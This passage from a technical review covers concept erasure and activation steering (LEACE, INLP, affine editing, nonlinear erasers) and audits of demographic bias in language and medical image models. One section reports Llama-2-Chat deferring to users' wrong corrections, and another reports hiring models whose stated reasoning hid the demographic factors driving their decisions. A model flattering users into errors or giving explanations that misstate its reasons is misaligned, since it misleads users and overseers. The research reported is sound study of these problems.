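Whitening lets LEACE use correlations between activations. Suppose men and women differ on average only in the first of two activations. Both have a variance of 1, and their correlation across all patients is 0.8. Setting the first activation to its overall average for everyone would hide sex from linear probes, with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces the first activation with the value predicted from the second. For example, a patient who is 2 above average on the first and 1 above on the second ends up 0.8 above average on the first. The groups' averages are still equal, but the mean squared change is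 only 0.36.

On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to chance, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another test, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

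Such collateral damage can distort conclusions about what a model uses. The team erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, working from first to last because each edit changes the input to later layers. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model does rely on this information. But an older eraser that ignores correlations raised the error to 3.24 bits, which would have made the model seem much more reliant on this information than it is.

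### Moving to the midpoint instead of zero

An edit inside a running language model can also fail by producing activations unlike any the model normally processes. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that setting race and gender directions to zero left Gemma-3, an open model from Google, unable to give valid answers. They therefore used affine concept editing:

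h′ = h − (u · h − b) u, where b = ½ (u · m₁ + u · m₂)

The direction u comes from the difference between the two groups' average activations, m₁ and m₂. Karvonen and Marks divide each coordinate of this difference by its standard deviation and scale the result to length 1. The target b is the midpoint between the two averages along u. If the averages lie at 9 and 11 along u, the edit sets every input's value to 10, which shifts a typical input by about 1. Setting the value to zero would shift it by about 10.

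The edit gives everyone the same value along u, but the group averages can still differ. Suppose they differ by 1 in each of two activations, whose standard deviations are 1 and 3. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation makes u point along (3, 1) instead of (1, 1), and the edited averages still differ by −0.2 and 0.6. A linear probe could use this difference, so affine concept editing in this form lacks LEACE's guarantee. Affine concept editing is designed to change what a model does with an attribute, which the next section discusses.

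### What equal averages leave behind

Even perfect linear erasure can leave an attribute fully readable. Suppose everyone in group A has activations (2, 0), while half of group B has (0, 1) and the other half (0, −1).

| Group | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B, first half | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B, second half | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |

Before erasure, the group averages are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate. LEACE and affine concept editing set this coordinate to 1 for everyone, while INLP sets it to 0. In each case, the group averages now coincide, and a logistic regression fitted to the edited points gives everyone the same probability. But the absolute value of the second coordinate is 0 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B, so a nonlinear probe can identify the group perfectly.

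Some linear rules can still predict the attribute better than chance here. If the groups are equally large, answering "B" whenever the second coordinate is above 0.5 is right 75% of the time. LEACE guarantees that no linear probe achieves a lower convex loss than a constant guess, but a linear cut-off can still be more than 50% accurate.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, had already found that much gender information remained in word embeddings after two published methods for removing gender bias. Hard-Debiased set most words' component along a gender direction to zero. GN-GloVe trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single coordinate, which users could then drop. Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original gender association, excluding openly gendered words such as "mother". They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of these words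 to predict which gender each word had leaned towards, and tested it on the rest.

| Test | Hard-Debiased: before → after | GN-GloVe: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear classifier | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters without labels | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |

The "before" figures for GN-GloVe come from standard GloVe embeddings trained on the same text. Gender remained recoverable because the methods hardly changed the similarities between most words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A résumé-screening classifier could learn from such groupings without using any explicitly gendered word.

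Some of this leftover information was probably linear, since a linear classifier in Ravfogel and colleagues' tests was still 80.7% accurate after ten hand-picked directions were removed. But even after 35 rounds of INLP had reduced linear classifiers to chance, a small neural network recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A different nonlinear classifier, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, was at chance on the same embeddings.

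### Erasing nonlinear information

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear attacker without damaging the rest of the representation, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute encrypted, and the method would have to break the encryption to find it.

Newer methods have nevertheless made progress against the attackers that researchers use in practice. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) first tried to recover race or gender from BERT embeddings of tweets and biographies after applying five earlier erasers. Even after the most thorough eraser, nonlinear classifiers beat the majority baseline by 8 to 14 points.

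The paper's own method, Obliviator, reduces the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly smooth functions of the representation correlate with functions of the attribute. In the example with groups A and B, the square of the second coordinate is a smooth function that correlates with group membership. If the set of functions is rich enough, HSIC is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. Obliviator trains a series of small networks to lower HSIC step by step while keeping task information, and it reduced the attacks' accuracy to about the majority baseline.

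Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, preserve the other information differently. One network, the encoder, compresses the activations h into an erased version z. A second network, the decoder, receives z and the attribute c and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises

average of ‖h − decoder(z, c)‖² + λ · HSIC(z, c)

The decoder gets the attribute separately, so z doesn't need to contain it, but z must contain everything else needed to rebuild h. λ sets the weight given to independence relative to accurate rebuilding. On the BERT biographies, attackers predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was 56% without using profession labels and 61% with them.

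Simai and colleagues prove that the erasure is complete and preserves as much information as possible if rebuilding is perfect and z is fully independent of the attribute. Training only approximates these conditions. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is not true in the biographies because some professions have many more women than others. If the content worth keeping reveals gender, no method can keep all of it and hide gender completely.

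### When the task and the attribute go together

Erasing an attribute can make a classifier less accurate when the attribute is correlated with what it predicts. Suppose two equally large groups write tweets, and 80% of one group's tweets are happy compared with 20% of the other's. If an eraser hides the group completely, any classifier must label the same share of both groups' tweets as happy, so it can be right at most 70% of the time. When Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on tweets with this imbalance, sentiment accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the groups had equal shares of happy tweets, it fell only from 76% to 75%. Akbari and colleagues also found that erasing race reduced sentiment accuracy more as the imbalance grew.

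An attribute hidden across a whole dataset can still be detectable among people with the same task label. Ravfogel and colleagues warned, for example, that a dataset could conceal gender overall but reveal it among nurses. The LEACE results suggest that this happened. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their correct profession, and combined the gaps for all professions into one figure. Erasure reduced this figure from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings raised it to 0.158. Because the measure compares women and men in the same profession, the embeddings must still have differed by gender within professions.

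*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable. Its main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The hospital wants to share embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients have a chest tube, a treatment for the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

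Consider any linear score for pneumothorax. Let m be its average for healthy patients (those without a pneumothorax), d the amount by which ill patients score higher on average, and π the share of patients who are ill. The subscript 1 means with a tube and 0 means without. The average score is m₁ + π₁d₁ with a tube and m₀ + π₀d₀ without. LEACE makes these equal on the data used to fit it, so

m₁ − m₀ = π₀d₀ − π₁d₁

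Now suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the average score is the same with and without the tube. Then m₁ = m₀ and d₁ = d₀ = d, which leaves (π₀ − π₁)d = 0. The shares are 0.11 and 0.88, so d must be zero. A linear score can therefore have the same average with and without the tube, both overall and within each diagnosis, only if its average is also the same for ill and healthy patients.

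Suppose the score keeps its signal, so that ill patients score 1 higher than healthy ones, with or without a tube. Patients with a tube must then score 0.77 lower than patients with the same diagnosis and no tube. Ill patients with a tube therefore average only 0.23 above healthy patients without one, which makes the treated cases hard to detect. Anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can also use the shift to infer whether the patient has a tube.

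Nonlinear erasure does not avoid this conflict. He and colleagues also proved that if an embedding is completely independent of the attribute but still informative about a task associated with that attribute, it must reveal something about the attribute among people with the same task label. This can happen even when the task and the attribute are not associated. For example, if they are two independent coin flips and the embedding records only whether they match, the embedding reveals nothing about the attribute by itself but reveals it completely when combined with the task label.

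### What the label reveals and what the embedding adds

He and colleagues therefore separate two sources of information. Imputation is what can be inferred from the diagnosis alone. Guessing "tube" for every ill patient gives an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.77 / 2, or 0.886 before rounding, without any embedding. Conditional leakage is what the embedding adds, measured by how well an attacker can distinguish patients with a tube from patients without one who have the same diagnosis.

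To reduce only the second, they developed task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which uses LEACE's formula with a different projection P. It finds the direction that separates patients with a tube from those without, once among ill patients and once among healthy ones, and removes both directions. It leaves the overall difference that comes from the diagnosis. The hospital needs both the tube and diagnosis labels to fit the edit, but can then apply it to new embeddings without knowing either.

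The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, the radiology model discussed earlier. The attacks use a linear or nonlinear classifier, whichever did better on validation data, except in the row for the linear attacker.

| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
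| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, an attacker with only the embedding still scores 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who compared only the overall scores, 0.804 from the embedding alone and 0.886 from the diagnosis alone, would wrongly conclude that the embedding added nothing. The same comparison would lead the auditor to rate TC-LEACE as leakier than LEACE, although the two leak about equally within diagnoses. TC-LEACE avoids about three quarters of the loss that LEACE causes for linear classifiers. The neural network loses little under either method, because LEACE mostly hides the disease signal from linear classifiers without removing it.

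The proof explains only part of the leakage within diagnoses. Some of the rest is nonlinear, and some arises because an eraser fitted to one set of patients fits new patients imperfectly. To separate these causes, He and colleagues fitted the erasers directly to the embeddings to be released. After LEACE, a linear attacker still scored 0.564 among healthy patients and 0.530 among ill ones. After TC-LEACE, the scores were 0.502 and 0.483, about chance. The leakage that the proof makes unavoidable for LEACE is therefore small in this case.

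The team then tested 85 pairs of CelebA labels, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four general image models. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser and 0.54 to 0.55 on photographs of new people. Attackers who knew the task label and could use a neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. Most of this leakage was nonlinear, since a linear attacker with the task label scored only 0.58 on CLIP embeddings. That score rose to 0.62 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs, as the theory predicts.

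TC-LEACE helped mainly with those strongly associated pairs. It avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused when linear classifiers compared people who differed in the sensitive attribute. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant on the test the team had chosen in advance, after correction for multiple tests. For the most weakly associated pairs, TC-LEACE did slightly worse than LEACE, possibly because it removes two directions instead of one.

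The medical evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and only 170 of the images show a tube without a pneumothorax. TC-LEACE estimated one of its directions in a 768-dimensional space from about 100 of these images. This small sample may explain why it did slightly worse than LEACE against the linear attacker on new patients.

Another published method, which Kim and colleagues used in their chest X-ray tests, can make leakage worse. It subtracts the part of each embedding that the attribute predicts. When it was applied to chest tubes, it raised a neural network's AUROC for detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.88 to 0.94 with RAD-DINO and from 0.80 to 0.95 with BiomedCLIP. The overall difference between the embeddings of patients with and without a tube consists partly of signs of pneumothorax. The method subtracts that whole difference from the embedding of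 every patient with a tube, which shifts these embeddings away from those of other patients with the same diagnosis and makes the tube easier to detect.

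## Does suppressing an attribute change what a language model does?

A probe cannot show whether a model uses an attribute, so researchers edit the model's activations while it runs and check whether its answers change. If editing a direction for gender closes a gap between men and women in a hiring test, information along that direction probably helped cause the gap.

Any large change to a model's activations may disturb its answers, so an edit that suppresses an attribute needs a control. The usual control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. If the random edit changes the answers as much as suppressing the attribute does, the effect probably has little to do with the attribute.

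A 2026 forum post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, includes this control. Its author steered Llama-2-Chat 13B along a direction for the user's education, like the one Chen and colleagues found. Each of 1,000 conversations contained a school maths problem, a correct answer from the model, and a user message insisting on a wrong answer without argument. In a follow-up, the author swapped the two answers, so that the model was wrong and the user was right.

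| Steering | Model accepts a wrong correction | Model accepts a right correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction | no change | 85% |

Without steering, the model accepted right corrections 24 points more often than wrong ones. Steering towards "educated" shrank that difference to 2.5 points, so the model's reply hardly depended on who was right. Its replies were also shorter, which suggests it was not rechecking the sum. These results weaken a commenter's argument that it is sensible to defer to a user who probably knows better. The experiment covers one old model and does not show how far an ordinary user's vocabulary or spelling would move the activations along this direction.

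### Hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks tested their edit on hiring decisions. They gave language models 111 real information technology résumés, with the names changed to suggest Black or White men or women, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

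The warnings seemed to work with simple prompts, where four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four warnings, and 15 points for some individual warnings.

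Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The commercial models' gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted a possible cause, all the phrases in Meta's description of its culture about welcoming people from all backgrounds.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap seen with Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

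The explanations did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Editing the activations worked much better than the warnings. Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a separate set of short, machine-written scenarios, so the edit cannot have relied on quirks of these résumés. They then moved the activations to the midpoint along both directions at every layer and token. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point.

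The main comparison was with the warnings, not with edits along random directions. An edit that disrupted the models generally might also shrink a gap, for example by making them accept nearly everyone. But in settings where the models had shown little bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. This makes general disruption less likely, though the models could have accepted different people at a similar rate.

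Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymous résumés in which only a college affiliation indicated race. They added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a university in the same two cities with mostly White students (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so removing names would not have prevented the bias.

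The edit reduced this gap too, even though its race direction came from scenarios that did not involve these colleges. This is good evidence that race was part of the reason for the gap. A college also suggests prestige and academic focus, which could influence the decision.

To see what the edit cost, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

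| Model | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The loss was negligible for two of the models, but the smallest model lost 3.7 points, which could matter in practice. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the Gemma-3 models are more sensitive because their activations are unusually large.

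Later audits mostly agree on the direction of the gaps. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on job applications for 177 occupations, with each candidate's group stated explicitly. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without a disability. In past experiments with human employers, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants.

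Wang and colleagues also compared ten models with their versions from before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates two and a half times as large. But the earlier versions had responded little to anything in an application, and post-training also increased the weight on qualifications three- to fivefold. Much of the increase in the gaps may therefore come from the models becoming more responsive to applications in general, though this would not explain why the gaps favour some groups and not others.

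The gaps may be shrinking in newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models with more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. OpenAI's models favoured White candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and the gap had disappeared by 2026. But Karvonen and Marks found that a few extra details can bring a gap back, so finding no gap on one set of prompts is only weak reassurance.

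### Film recommendations

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) studied less direct cues than names and colleges, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, a piece of teenage slang or a question about playground games. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched conversations for the study. The conversations in each set followed the same outline of topics and ended with the same request for five films. In some, every user message included a cue about one group, while another used neutral wording.

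Yan and colleagues tested five open models. They compared the plot summaries of the films each model recommended after the cued conversation with those of the films it recommended after the neutral one. They also used GPT-4o, with a fixed list of stereotypes, to measure the share of the five recommended films linked to the cued group. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues suggesting a White user did not change any model's recommendations.

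To relate these changes to the models' activations, the team calculated

s = ‖h₁ − h₀‖ / ‖h‖

h₁ is the list of activations at the end of the film request after the cued conversation, h₀ is the same after the neutral conversation, and h is the same for the request alone. The bars mean length, so s measures how far the cues moved the activations. The team averaged s over the layers that most influenced the cues' effect, then checked whether the films changed more in conversations with a larger s.

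They often did. The strongest correlation was 0.87, for cues suggesting an Asian user in Llama-3-8B. For cues suggesting a Black user, the correlations with the change in plots ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. Cues suggesting a White user had no significant effect on the films, and none of their correlations was above 0.34.

But s counts movement in any direction. An unusual or vivid cue could move both the activations and the recommendations a long way, whether or not the model associates the cue with a group. The correlations therefore help predict when a model will adapt its answer, but are weaker evidence of why it does.

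Real conversations contain several cues at once, so Yan and colleagues also combined cues for two attributes, such as race and gender. Together, the cues changed the films 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes each caused separately. For example, if race cues alone changed the plots by 0.20 and gender cues alone by 0.10, the two together would change them by about 0.19 to 0.22 instead of 0.30. Part of this shortfall may come from the measure, because almost any rewording of a conversation can change a film or two, and adding the separate changes counts that variation twice.

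Inside the models, the activation change caused by both sets of cues together was roughly a weighted sum of the changes caused by each, with average weights in Llama of 0.84 for race and 0.80 for gender. This does not fully explain the weaker effect on the films, because the weighted sum missed part of the activation change and later layers could also have reduced the effect.

The team then tried to remove one attribute's influence from these mixed conversations in three of the models. They averaged the activation changes for that attribute, took out any part that overlapped with the other attribute, and scaled the result to a direction v of length 1. While the model ran, they replaced its activations h with

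h′ = h − α (v · h) v

With α = 1, this is the same deletion as in INLP. The team went up to α = 5, which turns a value of 2 along v into −8. At that strength, the edit pushes the model the opposite way along v instead of removing the attribute's direction.

In Qwen3-8B, with cues for both race and age, the edit at α = 5 lowered the share of films linked to the user's race by 0.128, or about two thirds of a film per list of five. A random edit of matching size changed the share by 0.001. The targeted edit also changed the plots up to 9.2 times as much as an instruction to ignore demographics did in this model. In Mistral-7B, the instruction slightly strengthened the cue's effect in three of six tests. MMLU scores fell by at most 2.8 points with the edit at full strength and stayed within 0.6 points of the original at α = 1.

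Removing one attribute's influence without affecting the other was harder. The share of films linked to the target attribute fell significantly in seven of the 18 combinations of model, attribute pair and target. In three of those seven, the share linked to the other attribute did not change. The best case was Mistral, where an edit to remove gender lowered the gender-linked share by 0.169 and changed the race-linked share by 0.004. In Qwen, an edit to remove race lowered the race-linked share by 0.130 but also lowered the age-linked share by 0.104. In Llama, two edits meant to remove age lowered only the share of films linked to race or gender.

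Even the successful edits may not have removed a representation of race or gender. When a user mentions Kwanzaa, a model could recommend films related to Black culture just by continuing the subject, without inferring anything about the user. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish between the two possibilities. They also did not check whether a probe could still find the attribute after the edit.

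Neplenbroek and colleagues compared Gemma's salary recommendations for pairs of users in real conversations. When the two users had discussed different topics, the recommendations differed by an average of $1,677 if the users belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they did not. When they had discussed the same topic, the average differences were $1,483 and $1,508. Suppressing a direction for the user's group would therefore leave most of this variation in place. An instruction to ignore the user's characteristics had little effect, except on political questions.

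### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

A model may need to recognise that a name is Korean, for example to translate it, without assuming anything about the person's job. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether an edit can change one of these behaviours without changing the other. They asked Gemma-2-9B to assign a race or gender to names, where there is a reasonable answer, and to jobs, where any answer is a stereotype. For jobs, they measured how far the model's answers were from an equal split between groups.

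They then switched off the directions, found by sparse autoencoders, that most influenced the model's answers about names. For race, this reduced stereotyping of jobs by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. For gender, stereotyping fell by 6.1% and accuracy rose slightly. The model's accuracy on names shows that it was not answering at random, which this measure would also count as free of stereotypes.

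The effect depended heavily on which directions Shan and Mueller removed. When they removed only race directions that both influenced the answers and correlated with the group, stereotyping rose by more than 95% in some cases. In the job task, removing directions that merely correlated with race lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reduced stereotyping. Removing the most influential directions also backfired when the model matched jobs to levels of education. Its answers became 75.5% less like US labour statistics, because it began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for almost every job.

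Hu and colleagues edited individual neurons instead. They asked three models to guess patients' race from sentences in hospital notes that only hinted at it. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen2.5-7B tended to make the same mistake, while Mistral-7B more often labelled White patients as Black.

The team then made the activations of the neurons linked to the wrong label strongly negative by multiplying positive values by −5 and negative values by 5. Neurons identified using sentences that stated a patient's race had the larger effect. Suppressing them eliminated the most common mistake in all three models. The new answers were right in every case for Qwen, about 80% of cases for Llama and 75% for Mistral.

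Some of the original mistakes remained after suppressing neurons found with sentences that only hinted at race. In Llama, these neurons were more active than the others but influenced the answer less, so a neuron's activity is a poor guide to its importance. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network carry the same hints and compensate for the suppressed neurons.

Even the stronger result is limited, because the test used the cases that the models had misclassified. A model that can no longer easily answer "Asian" will make fewer mistakes on White patients it had called Asian, but it may also get more Asian patients wrong, and the test does not measure those new errors. Stronger edits also made the models unstable. With a factor of 20 instead of 5, 63% of Qwen's answers matched none of the options.

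### Internal differences that do not reach the answer

In other experiments, an attribute changes a model's activations but has little visible effect on its answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for such differences in how models represent a user's expertise. They subtracted the average activations for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from those for sentences claiming long experience. They then scored a user's expertise by where the user's message fell along the resulting direction.

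Fuentes and Mueller then asked three models questions from 20 professions, adding a line such as "For reference, I'm a woman". The models' expertise scores varied with the stated gender, race and income. To see whether the answers varied too, the researchers measured the reading level of each answer from its word length, sentence length and number of uncommon words. Income affected the reading level, but race and gender hardly did.

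A figure caption in the article reports no significant differences by race or gender, but it is unclear whether this refers to the expertise scores, the reading level or both. When the user also stated a relevant profession, the differences in expertise scores between groups usually shrank in two models but often grew in the third.

Steering along the expertise direction raised or lowered the reading level of the models' answers and also changed their hiring decisions on a version of Karvonen and Marks's résumés. Pushing the activations towards "novice" cut the share of candidates hired from 78.4% to 52.7% in Gemma-2-9B and from 95.3% to 41.2% in Llama-3-8B. However, hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups.

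These results are compatible, because steering can move the activations much further than a name does. Suppose steering by 10 units lowers the hiring rate by 25 percentage points, while changing the name moves the score by only 0.2 units. If the effect is proportional, the name would lower the hiring rate by half a point. With 111 résumés, a single changed decision changes the rate by 0.9 points, so an experiment of this size would probably miss the difference. Karvonen and Marks also found only small gaps until they added details about the company.

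Another possible explanation is that Llama does not normally rely on this direction when hiring, even though a large push along it changes the outcome. The candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted.

Newer models may use their guesses about a user for some requests and not others. In informal tests in 2026, two invented users asked Gemini 3.1 Pro the same question about salary. One had mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other had mentioned double shifts and trouble heating a flat. The model advised the first to ask for about $147,500 and the second about $145,000, though when asked afterwards, it estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000.

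When asked for book recommendations, however, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 were more likely to suggest romances after a cheerful message with an emoji, and science fiction or thrillers after a blunt one. They also predicted that the writer of the cheerful message was a woman. Travel advice varied in a similar way, but medical advice did not.

Developers would have reason to train models to ignore class and gender in advice about pay but not in advice about novels. However, these tests used only a few prompts, and the emoji could have changed which books the model recommended by suggesting a light-hearted mood. In the salary test, Gemini estimated the users' incomes only when asked, so it may not have made the estimate while giving advice.

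### Steering towards what the user has said

A developer could correct the model's guess instead of suppressing the attribute. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández simulated users who introduced themselves as members of one group, such as men, and then asked about hobbies or foods associated with another. After six rounds, probes on Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations for some groups.

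The researchers then added the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. This made the model rank that group as most likely in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. Its answers to questions such as which films represent the user's background also mentioned that group more often. When the addition was too large, the answer was only the group's name.

When users had not said anything about themselves, the researchers instead steered towards a "no information" class, which the probe had learned from introductions without personal details. This mostly failed. For some attributes, the model's word probabilities for the stereotyped group fell, but its answers to indirect questions mentioned that group more often. This may be because adding a "no information" direction leaves the directions for race or gender in place. Karvonen and Marks's edit changes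 those directions, which may be why it worked better.

Suppressing an attribute can also remove useful behavior. An edit that removes the influence of age could eliminate stereotypes but also stop the model from suggesting suitable films to a user who seems to be a child. Yan and colleagues therefore present their edit as a way to study causes, not as a fairness tool ready for use. They add that someone could use the same direction to strengthen a stereotype.

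A hiring tool can apply an edit to every résumé, because race and gender should not affect any of its decisions. A user's age or background matters for some requests to a general chatbot but not for others, so the chatbot's developers would also have to decide when to apply the edit.

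## Does removing demographic information make image models fairer or more private?

Researchers who want to remove demographic information from medical image models usually worry that the models use it as a shortcut, for example by treating youth as a sign of health. A model that does this will miss more of the young people who are ill. The argument is that a model unable to recognise youth would have to rely on signs of the disease itself. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, a 2026 paper, attributes models' worse performance for some groups to such shortcuts. Askari and Golnari test a similar argument about privacy, that a patient may be easier to single out if a representation encodes who the patient is.

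### Encoding and unfairness often go together

CheXzero encodes age, sex and race, and Yang and colleagues found that it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. These gaps were larger than the radiologists'.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports the largest test of the link between encoding and unfairness. It covers 3,456 networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, with varying diagnoses, attributes, training methods and settings. For each network, the study measured how well a linear probe could predict the attribute and how much the share of missed illness differed between groups. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that detect whether a scan is normal, 0.71 for race in networks that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in networks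 that detect a collapsed lung. These correlations do not establish that encoding caused the gaps, since a single training setting could affect both.

The share of enlarged hearts that models missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 and over. Either adversarial training or giving more weight to the group with the worst results removed most of this difference while keeping AUROC similar. But among networks that detect normal scans, those with smaller gaps in missed illness had larger differences between groups in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates of illness.

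In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) used a simpler method that needs no demographic labels. They randomly rotated, sheared, shrank and warped the training images. Networks trained on these images encoded less about race, age and sex, and their error rates differed less between groups. For chest X-rays, the gap fell by 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex. Distorting images is also a standard way to help networks cope with new data, so the improvement may have little to do with the loss of demographic information.

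### Fairness at a new hospital

A network that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. The 2024 team tested their Boston-trained networks on five other collections of X-rays. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the correlation was positive but weak. Another network, trained on CheXpert, wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston scans, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and only 0.8 for men.

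A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing any data from the new hospital. The team compared eight rules for making that choice, across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the network that revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing the network that had been fairest in Boston. Adversarial training also did better than the other training methods. These results are the best evidence for the common argument, but the evidence is more limited for race than for age or sex because only one of the five outside collections records race.

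### Erasing age reduced some gaps

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from CheXpert embeddings, then trained small neural networks on the edited embeddings to detect disease. The table shows how much more often these networks misclassified ill patients as healthy in each group than in a reference group. The reference group is patients aged 60 to 80 for the age rows and White patients for the last row.

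| Group | BiomedCLIP: before → after | RAD-DINO: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 → 0.054 | 0.136 → 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 → 0.035 | 0.069 → 0.051 |
| 80 and over | −0.027 → +0.035 | not given |
| Black patients | 0.095 → 0.044 | 0.106 → 0.096 |

The gap for patients under 40 shrank by about two thirds with BiomedCLIP and by a quarter with RAD-DINO, while AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02. The change for Black patients was too uncertain to count as an improvement. RAD-DINO's gaps may have shrunk less because erasure was less complete. A nonlinear probe could still predict age with an AUROC of 0.69 in RAD-DINO, compared with 0.56 in BiomedCLIP.

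The result for the oldest patients suggests how erasure works. The BiomedCLIP classifiers missed illness in people over 80 slightly less often than in the reference group before erasure, and more often afterwards. If the classifiers had been treating old age as a sign of illness and youth as a sign of health, erasing age would help ill young people and harm ill old people, as happened here. It might also cause more false alarms among healthy young people, but Askari and Golnari do not report whether it did. They did not repeat the erasure on their second dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, where the original gaps followed a different pattern.

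### Erasure did not hide who was in the training data

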